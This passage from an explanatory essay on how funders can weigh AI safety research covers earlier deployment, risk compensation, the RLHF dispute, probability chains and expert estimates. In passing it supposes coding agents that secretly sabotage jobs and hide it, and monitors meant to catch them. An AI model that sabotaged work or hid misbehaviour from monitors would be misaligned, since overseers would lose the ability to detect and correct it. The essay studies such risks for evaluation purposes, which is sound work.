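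In a discussion of the post, Critch accepted a simple model of the argument. Suppose a company releases a system once it is 95% reliable. Reliability is now 90% and rises by one percentage point a year, so the release comes in five years. If safety researchers add another point a year, the release comes in two and a half years. The research only makes the release earlier, because the system is 95% reliable on release day in both cases.

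A commenter objected that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose the company releases the system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 120. Reliability is now 60 and speed is 40, and each rises by five points a year. Without the research, the release comes after two years, with reliability at 70. If the research immediately adds ten points to reliability, the release comes after one year, with reliability at 75. Half of the ten-point gain makes the released product safer, and the rest lets the company release it earlier.

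Critch replied that reliability matters so much in practice that it can roughly be treated as the only factor. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, since nobody will buy a coding agent that keeps deleting their files, but much less plausible for an agent that sabotages one job in a million and hides it. Such a fault would hardly affect sales, so fixing it would make the product safer without bringing its release forward much. An evaluator can find out which case applies by asking what held up the developer's last few releases.

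The threshold can also rise. Critch argues that computer scientists can help most by showing that a demand on companies is technically feasible, because governments find it hard to require something that companies can call impossible. If the Toronto team's work allowed a regulator to demand 99% instead of 95%, released systems would be safer even on Critch's model.

### A later failure that is worse

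A rock climber is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk. You are sure that she will fall at some point. The chalk will help her climb higher first, so it will turn a broken ankle into a death. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that much safety work may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will occur. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
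2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

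Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety takes fine control, which destruction doesn't need. And even if defences keep pace on average, the danger will sometimes get ahead. These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't make failure certain. If the chance of failure is 5% this year and halves every year, the chance of never failing is about 90%, although no single year is perfectly safe. Failure is eventually certain if the annual chance never drops below some fixed floor above zero, but if the chance stayed at 0.01%, the average wait would be 10,000 years.

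Safety work can still increase expected deaths even if the larger failure it might lead to is uncertain. Suppose that without a safety measure, a failure will kill 20,000 people, and that with it, there is a 10% chance of a failure that kills a million. Expected deaths are 20,000 without the measure and 100,000 with it.

The argument is more vulnerable in its comparison of *first* failures. A climber with a broken ankle goes home, but AI developers might apologise and carry on. Suppose that a failure killing a million people is coming unless something prevents it. Without the safety measure, a smaller failure kills 20,000 first, and there is a chance *q* that it frightens people into stopping. With the measure there is no early failure, but there is a chance *r* that the extra time and knowledge prevent the large one. Expected deaths are then

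without the measure: 20,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000

with the measure: (1 − *r*) × 1,000,000.

The measure does better whenever *r* is greater than *q* − 0.02. So the disagreement is about whether a small disaster or more safety research would do more to prevent a large disaster.

Nobody knows either number, but there are reasons to doubt that *q* is high. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that people are not prepared to take full advantage of a warning shot, partly because nobody can analyse in detail what went wrong inside an AI. Cappelen and colleagues consider the possibility that an early failure would be too mild to stop AI capabilities from advancing. They think it somewhat naive to hope that a bigger failure would stop the advance permanently, but admit that they have no conclusive argument.

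The conclusion also applies to fewer measures than it seems to. Cappelen and colleagues exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't obviously make the instruments more dangerous later. They concede that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, because a falling climber can grab them. One reader objected that the central safety proposal is to pause AI development, which is more like asking the climber to come down. An evaluator can therefore ask whether a method only helps a developer reach more powerful systems before something goes badly wrong, or also limits the damage when it does. A monitor that lets staff halt an agent halfway through sabotage does both to some degree.

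### A good result that replaces other defences

Stratil notes that giving people drugs that prevent HIV infection may increase risky sex and other sexually transmitted infections. Developers could similarly respond to a reassuring safety result by taking more risks.

Suppose a developer's limits on file access block 80% of its agents' attempts at sabotage. The developer installs the Toronto monitor, which caught 90% of attempts in tests, and lifts the limits because they slow the agents down. If the monitor does as well in real use, the share of attempts that succeed falls from 20% to 10%. If it catches only 60% of real attempts, the share doubles to 40%, because the developer gave up the limits for a monitor that was less effective than it believed. If the developer had kept both defences and they failed independently, only 8% of attempts would have succeeded.

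In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika responded to this worry by noting that many companies had no credible safety efforts, but also wanted the field to guard against a false sense of security in the future. That precaution is needed now, since Anthropic publishes long, reassuring assessments like the one METR doubted.

The evaluator can look for this harm by comparing what the agents were allowed to do before and after the monitor was introduced, and asking who proposed each change and why. If the developer had already decided to lift the limits, the monitor did not cause the change.

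### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) involves all these worries. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers and say which they prefer. Researchers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the original model to give answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers did much of the early work on the method. In late 2022 OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which became a major commercial success.

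Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in 2023. He argued that researchers will struggle to make progress on difficult alignment problems until somebody has built the simple solutions and seen where they fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also use many of the same techniques. He thought the commercial effect was small, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

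He also rejected the charge that RLHF gives a false sense of security by covering up problems. He argued that companies would otherwise cover up the same problems with cruder fixes, and that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF.

A critic in the discussion that followed thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated the extra investment at about $10 billion. That sounded absurd to Christiano until the critic explained that total investment was $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the increase 2% to 5%. By the end, Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had probably brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic thought it was eight to sixteen weeks.

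These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. The safety researchers' share depends on whether OpenAI could have made nearly as good a product without RLHF, and whether someone else would have had the method ready in time if they had not developed it. If ChatGPT's effect was 12 weeks, the middle of the critic's range, and RLHF accounts for half of it, then RLHF contributed six weeks. If there was also a 75% chance that someone else would have supplied the method, the safety researchers' expected contribution is a week and a half. Christiano thought the answer to both questions was largely yes. The critic doubted that imitation could have stopped a chatbot from saying offensive things, and wanted to see RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano or OpenAI before believing that others would have done the work.

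Later evidence was less informative than it seemed. When ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, the critic raised the estimate of its impact by half. That popularity is evidence of ChatGPT's impact, but it doesn't show how much of the impact was due to RLHF. Then Microsoft released a chatbot that behaved erratically, and the critic took this as showing what happens without RLHF. This relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and others in the discussion thought Microsoft had just done the training badly.

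To better answer the first question, researchers could take a model from that period, train one copy with RLHF and another on well-chosen examples at the same cost, and compare how useful and how embarrassing they are. Emails and research plans from 2020 and 2021 would help answer the second question by showing how close other companies were to using the method. The later adoption of RLHF by so many companies would not settle either question, because people often adopt a method that is only slightly better than the alternatives.

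This evidence could not settle whether the earlier arrival was bad. Christiano expected a slower start to lead to faster and more abrupt progress later, and thought most good safety work would happen once researchers had more dangerous systems to study. The critic expected the earlier arrival to bring more companies into the race and make regulators' work harder. RLHF probably hastened commercial AI, but by less than four months on both sides' figures, and nobody has shown that those months made a catastrophe more likely. Christiano's defence doesn't cover every later refinement of the method. He wrote that such work needs its own argument that it addresses important failures.

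### Showing that a suspected harm is small

Almost any useful research could make some system more capable or somebody more confident. If the evaluator treats each of these possibilities as a serious objection, she will reject almost all of it, including work that would have prevented a disaster. She should hold harms to the same standard as benefits by asking who would act differently, what they would do and when. If nobody can answer after a proper search, she should take the harm off the list.

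Each harm that remains needs a test that could clear the project:

- **Capability.** The team compares a model with and without the method and finds no gain on general tests. The comparison has to be precise, since "no gain, give or take one point" is reassuring and "no gain, give or take ten" isn't.
- **Earlier deployment.** The developer had set the release date before it saw the results, or was waiting for something else, such as chips.
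- **A worse failure later.** The method limits the damage from a failure as well as making one less likely, or developers would have reached the same level of power at the same time without it.
- **False reassurance.** Developers who adopt the method keep their other defences.

A small sample can support the last of these only weakly. If none of 20 developers loosened its limits after installing the monitor, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 14%, assuming the 20 are typical. With five developers, the bound is 45%. Bonell and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes detect a harm too rare for one study by combining several, but only if all the studies measure it the same way. Funders could arrange this by asking every project that produces a monitor to record the same few facts about access before and after installation.

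Finding a real harm need not end the project. Some youth programmes increased drug use because teenagers in loosely run groups encouraged each other's bad habits. Bonell and colleagues suggest that giving the groups more structure can avoid this. Similarly, the foundation could make its grant only if a developer promises to keep its file limits for a year after installing the monitor. The foundation could also compare what the monitor catches with what the limits would have stopped anyway.

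## Estimating the size of the risk reduction

A foundation that has found a way to limit a project's harms still has to decide whether the project is worth the money. For that it needs a rough idea of how much risk the research removes. The evaluator can get one by multiplying the steps of the causal chain together and subtracting any risk the work adds:

net risk reduction = *B* × *s* × *L1* × *L2* × *L3* × *L4* × *L5* − *A*

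The steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with their five links, can serve as the example. All the values here are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | Baseline risk: the chance of catastrophe over the stated period without the research | 5% |
| *s* | The share of that risk that would disappear if every link held | 30% |
| *L1* | The chance that the method reveals misbehaviour ordinary tests miss | 0.7 |
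| *L2* | The chance that developers use it, given L1 | 0.5 |
| *L3* | The chance that its findings change a training or release decision, given L1 and L2 | 0.4 |
| *L4* | The chance that the changed decision makes the system safer, given L1 to L3 | 0.5 |
| *L5* | The chance that nothing else would have done the job, given L1 to L4 | 0.4 |
| *A* | Risk the research adds | 0 for now |

0.05 × 0.30 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.00042

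The research lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.042 percentage points, from 5% to 4.958%, so it has about one chance in 2,400 of preventing one. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the research saves about 3.4 million lives in expectation, and a funder could reasonably pay for it.

A very small increase in risk would cancel this benefit. If the research makes developers slightly overconfident and that raises the baseline risk from 5% to 5.05%, *A* is 0.05 percentage points and the project does more harm than good.

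The harm may also depend on fewer steps than the benefit. A developer could become overconfident as soon as it adopts the method, and the chance of adoption is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If adoption then raised the risk by 0.12 points, the expected harm would be 0.35 × 0.12 = 0.042 points, which would cancel the whole benefit.

### Counting the same thing twice

L5 is the easiest term to get wrong. The baseline is the risk without the research, so it should already allow for other safeguards. If the forecasters who supplied the 5% assumed that developers would keep today's safeguards and add nothing, the evaluator needs L5 to allow for later safeguards and for other teams who might have done the same research. If the forecasters had already allowed for those, she should leave L5 out, and the estimate rises to 0.105 points. She has to ask them what they assumed.

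An evaluator can also count limited adoption twice. She might halve the share because only half of the important developers will use the method, then set L2 at 0.5 for the same reason. She should account for each doubt in only one place and record where.

She also has to check whether a reduction is given in percentage points or as a share of the baseline risk. A reduction of 0.042 percentage points is 0.84% of the 5% baseline, so the same result will look twenty times larger if a project reports it as "a 0.84% reduction in risk".

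### How errors grow along the chain

Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure that the true value of each link lies between half and double her estimate. If her five errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and independent errors add up as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the combined error is a factor of

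2^√5 ≈ 4.7.

Her 0.042 points then becomes a range from about 0.009 to 0.2.

If the errors are fully correlated, none of them cancel and the factor is 2⁵ = 32. This could happen if she is an optimist, or if all five estimates depend on her view of one company. The bottom of the range falls to about 0.001 points. Doubling every link would raise the top to 1.3 points, but capping each probability at 1 reduces that to 0.96 points. The errors are probably somewhere between independent and fully correlated.

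The calculation so far treats the baseline and the share as known. If the baseline is uncertain by a factor of ten, and that error is independent of the others, the combined factor rises from 4.7 to about 16. Perfect knowledge of all five links would only reduce it to ten. Careful work on the links therefore does little to reduce the uncertainty in the absolute figure while people disagree this much about the baseline.

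### Finding the link to study next

In a sensitivity analysis, the evaluator changes one input at a time, from the lowest value she finds plausible to the highest, and sees how far the answer moves. Because the formula is a product, what counts is the ratio between the two values. These ranges are invented too:

| Input | Plausible range | Risk reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1% to 20% | 0.008 to 0.168 |
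| Share | 10% to 50% | 0.014 to 0.070 |
| L1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.030 to 0.054 |
| L2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.025 to 0.059 |
| L3 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.011 to 0.074 |
| L4 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.017 to 0.067 |
| L5 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.021 to 0.063 |

The estimated risk reduction depends most on the baseline chance of catastrophe, but that baseline is a poor subject for the next study. A few months of work will not settle the disagreement about it, and it rarely changes which agenda to prefer because it is the same for every agenda aimed at that catastrophe.

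The evaluator should look for an input that she can learn about and that could change the decision. Suppose the foundation will pay for any project that removes at least 0.02 points. Lowering L1, L2 or L5 to its lowest value still leaves the project above that threshold, so studying one of them alone would not change the grant. Lowering either L3 or L4 could bring the project below it. L3 is probably cheaper to study, because it needs records and interviews, while L4 needs new tests. If she finds that L3 is below about 0.19, the foundation should spend its money elsewhere.

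Changing one input at a time doesn't show what happens when several are wrong together, so she can have a computer draw all seven at random from their ranges a few thousand times. She can run this simulation twice, first with independent draws and then with the links rising and falling together. If the foundation would make the same decision either way, she doesn't need to settle how correlated the links are.

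### Does multiplying understate the total?

Some people distrust the whole procedure, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades and in 2016 named it the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had done four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would do the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

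Yudkowsky argues that three errors can make estimates too low when people multiply the probabilities of many stages. People use the probability they currently assign to each stage, instead of its probability given that all the earlier stages have succeeded. They forget that the outcome may be reached in other ways. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so dividing an event into enough stages can make it look nearly impossible.

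The error about earlier stages applies directly to alignment research. Suppose half of developers are careful, and for them L2, L3 and L4 each have a 0.8 chance of holding. The other half are careless, and for them each link has a 0.2 chance. Across all developers, each link taken alone has a 0.5 chance, and multiplying gives 0.5³ = 12.5%. The true figure is

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%.

The simple product is less than half of that. A developer that has adopted the method is probably one of the careful ones, so the probability of L3 should rise to 0.68 if L2 holds, and the probability of L4 should rise to about 0.76 if both L2 and L3 hold.

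Links can also be negatively correlated, in which case the simple product of their probabilities is too high. For example, a developer in a hurry might act on the findings at once by training the model on the same scenarios that exposed the problem. The hurry would cause L3 to hold and L4 to fail.

Jeff Kaufman, whose work Yudkowsky had called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), defending his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Each of his probabilities was conditional on the earlier steps, as he had said in a footnote, and he had left out other routes because he thought them far less likely. He also pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works much better than guessing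 the total.

Kaufman is right that multiplying conditional probabilities is a correct method, and one bad forecast about Trump is only weak evidence against it, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. But businesses can estimate each probability by counting the visitors who reach each step, and an alignment evaluator can't. Kaufman also concedes that it is really hard to imagine three surprising things happening and then think as if you had seen them happen.

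Other routes are the stronger part of the objection. In the example, L1 to L4 multiply to 7%. The steering results might also prompt other researchers to build more realistic tests, or persuade a regulator to require them. The chance that at least one of several independent routes succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *pₙ*).

With three independent routes at 7% each, the combined chance is 1 − 0.93³ = 19.6%. The risk reduction then rises from 0.042 to 0.117 points, if the share and L5 are the same for all three. But routes are seldom fully independent. If all three depend on the same manager agreeing to a delay, L3 succeeds or fails for all of them together, and the combined chance falls to 17.5%.

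An enthusiast can inflate an estimate by adding routes, just as a sceptic can lower one by adding stages. TFD points out in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that slightly overestimating each of many routes produces a large overestimate of the total. Ten independent routes with a true chance of 3% each give a total of 26%. Someone who puts each at 10% because 3% sounds dismissive will get 65%.

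An evaluator can check her estimates by splitting a link in two. If she gave L3 a chance of 0.4, she might split it into "the findings arrive before the decision" and "the manager acts on them". If she now gives each half 0.5, L3 has dropped to 0.25 without any new evidence, and she should find out which answer is wrong before going on. It also helps to guess the total directly before multiplying. If the guess and the product differ widely, either could be wrong, but she has good reason to look for a missing route or a link whose probability she failed to condition on the others.

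### What expert judgement can supply

Most of the numbers in the formula will have to be people's estimates. Experienced safety researchers are a natural source, but an evaluator should use their estimates carefully, because there is some evidence that their judgements don't agree well.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs who discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

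The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, only narrowly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would match those labels 77% of the time. Every other model in the test scored within the range that guessing could produce, with the lowest at about 41%. For now, a funder shouldn't use a model's preferences as a substitute for these experts'.

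The 77% figure makes the researchers' judgement look more reliable than it was. When they worked alone, they agreed with each other 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only judgements that a researcher felt strongly about after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, the team conceded that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The researchers also spent only around ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

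What would 77% agreement imply about accuracy? Assume that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.77, so *p* ≈ 0.87.

For the original 53%, the same equation gives *p* ≈ 0.62. But independence is a generous assumption for people who work in the same small field. If they all learned from one influential paper that a technique carries over to larger models, and it doesn't, they will always agree on the wrong answer.

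*TASTE* did not carry out the proposals to see which worked, because for much of safety research no result would settle the question. The researchers also judged each proposal's quality rather than how much risk it would remove, so a well-designed study of a minor problem could deserve a 5. *TASTE* is therefore good evidence of how far experts agree on what makes research good, but it provides no evidence about whether their estimates of catastrophic risk are right. Where an experiment can settle which choice was better, an evaluator can score people's judgement against the result.

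About 17% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions arose because somebody had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. An evaluator who gets L4 estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 from two experts should find out which of these explains the difference before she averages the estimates. If the experts expect different results from the same experiment, she can fund that experiment.

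She can also learn which experts' estimates to trust. L2 and L3 concern events that people can check within a year or two, so she can ask each expert for a dozen forecasts about which developers will adopt which methods, and compare them with what happens. If only three in ten of an expert's 70% forecasts come true, she should discount that expert's estimates. A good record on adoption is only weak evidence of skill at estimating the baseline, because forecasters get no feedback on their baseline estimates.

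### Published attempts to value safety work

Several people have estimated how much safety work reduces catastrophic risk. Their estimates differ enormously, and most depend almost entirely on one or two assumptions.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models to compare programmes that draw people into the field. The models are now mainly of historical interest. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures the programmes' benefit in "quality-adjusted research years". One such year is roughly a year's work by an average research scientist on a standard topic, with more weight given to more able people and more relevant topics. The estimated cost-effectiveness of a $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference was about 6,000 times that of a $9 million fellowship for young people.

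Much of that result came from assuming that the event would slightly change what hundreds of established researchers worked on for years. One reader found it surprising that a social event could be worth half a research year per guest. The result also depended heavily on the weights for relevance. The modellers counted one topic as ten times as valuable as the standard and another as a hundred times, and acknowledged that two reasonable people could differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The value they gave to later research mattered too. They assumed that research loses 20% of its value with each year's delay, so six research years in eight years' time were worth one today. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, because better models will be available to study, a quarter of a research year in eight years' time would be worth one today.

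Publishing the code was useful because it let a reader check for the tenfold difference in ability that the student models were supposed to include, and report that it didn't seem to be there. But the models estimate research years, which measure activity, and stop before L1. A funder who wants to estimate the change in risk has to supply the remaining steps from research years to risk.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI Safety* goes straight to the end of the chain. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so the 0.042 points in the worked example come to 420 microdooms. The estimate is that one extra career in AI safety averts 49. In a simpler version, *Microdooms averted by working on AI Safety* assumes that expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by ten percentage points, then divides by the number of people added:

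0.10 / 9,650 ≈ 10 microdooms each.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the ten-point figure, which no evidence establishes. A third version of the estimate, which assumes that a few people produce most of the risk reduction, gives 31 microdooms averted for a typical person and 269 for someone better than 90% of the field.

Dividing a field's total risk reduction by the number of people in it can also exaggerate what the next person adds. A reader of *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* noticed this in an estimate that gave the whole field a 10% chance of averting disaster and shared the credit equally. Suppose 500 people would have an 8% chance and 1,000 people a 10% chance. The average contribution among the 1,000 is 0.01 percentage points, but the last 500 add an average of only 0.004 each, which is the more relevant figure for a funder deciding whether to support one more project.

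*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, April 2026) presents a calculator that assumes each doubling of cumulative research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage. A commenter elsewhere had suggested 5% to 10%. Hazem was least confident about this input and said that nobody had measured it. The baseline was wrong because the post attributed a 0.75% estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose published estimate was 25%. Hazem thinks the error arose while Claude was finding sources.

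The effect of the mistake is easy to calculate. Suppose people have done 10,000 years of safety research, and each doubling cuts the risk by 7%. One more year then cuts it by about one part in 100,000. That is 2.6 microdooms if the baseline risk is 25%, and 0.08 if it is 0.75%. Hazem posted a correction and now endorses the article only as an illustration of sceptical assumptions. Anyone who takes a baseline from somebody else's summary risks making the same mistake.

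None of these estimates accounts well for the possibility that safety work does harm. In a discussion of *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI Safety Research*, its author admitted to "gigantic error bars" and expected some people's work to be net negative, though everyone disagreed about whose. A commenter on Hazem's post thought that nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of how safety work had done harm in the past and a plan to avoid repeating it. The commenter considered this theory more important than adjusting a model's inputs. That seems right for a single project, because a better estimate of L2 doesn't help if the project increases risk.

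Michael Dickens mostly avoided calculating the size of the risk reduction when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned him to survey the field for neglected projects. Rethink Priorities summarises his report as covering 34 areas and 77 organisations, but Dickens says he reviewed only two areas, advocacy about existential risk from AI and the effects of advanced AI on animals. He worked on the report for three months and sometimes spent only an hour on a topic that could have filled a doctoral dissertation. He recommends four projects without ranking them, including talking to policymakers and drafting legislation.

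He left out alignment research because it already gets much more money than advocacy and because other funders were looking for neglected ideas in it. He also puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 25% to 75%, which favours work that produces results quickly. Both are sensible reasons for choosing where to look, but they don't show that alignment projects are worse. He never compared any, and a well-funded field can still contain an excellent project that nobody has funded.

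| Attempt | Result | Inputs that drive it |
|---|---|---|
| *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and its companion models | Research years per dollar | Relevance of the topic; how fast research loses value |
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI Safety* | 10 to 269 microdooms per career | The assumed effect of a larger field |
| Hazem | Expected value of a career | Baseline risk; effect of each doubling of research |
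| Dickens | Four unranked projects | How neglected an area is; how soon advanced AI arrives |

### A number, a range or a ranking

A single number is useful as an upper limit. For the steering work, the limit is the baseline times the share, or 1.5 points. The best guess of 0.042 points should appear only beside the inputs that produced it, so that readers who disagree with an input can substitute their own. Outside a worked example, the evaluator should round it to 0.04 because the last digit is not meaningful.

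A range is better when the funder has a threshold. If the whole range is above the foundation's threshold of 0.02 points, the foundation can go ahead without a more precise estimate. The example's range of 0.009 to 0.2 points includes the threshold, so either the evaluator does more work on L3 or the foundation accepts the chance that the true value is below 0.02.

When an evaluator compares projects, the evidence often supports only a ranking. If two projects address the same share of the same risk, *B* and *s* cancel, which removes the largest source of uncertainty. The ranking can still be wrong. Suppose one project's estimate is twice the other's, and each is uncertain by a factor of 4.7. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the project with the higher estimate has only about a 70% chance of being better. The evaluator could call such projects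 roughly equal and let the funder choose on other grounds, such as which will produce evidence sooner.

Added risk doesn't cancel in this way, since one project may reassure developers and the other may not. Before ranking the projects, the evaluator should ask whether each could plausibly increase the risk. The steering work could, because raising the baseline by one part in 120 would be enough. She should open her report to the foundation with this possibility and say which facts about developers' behaviour would rule it out.
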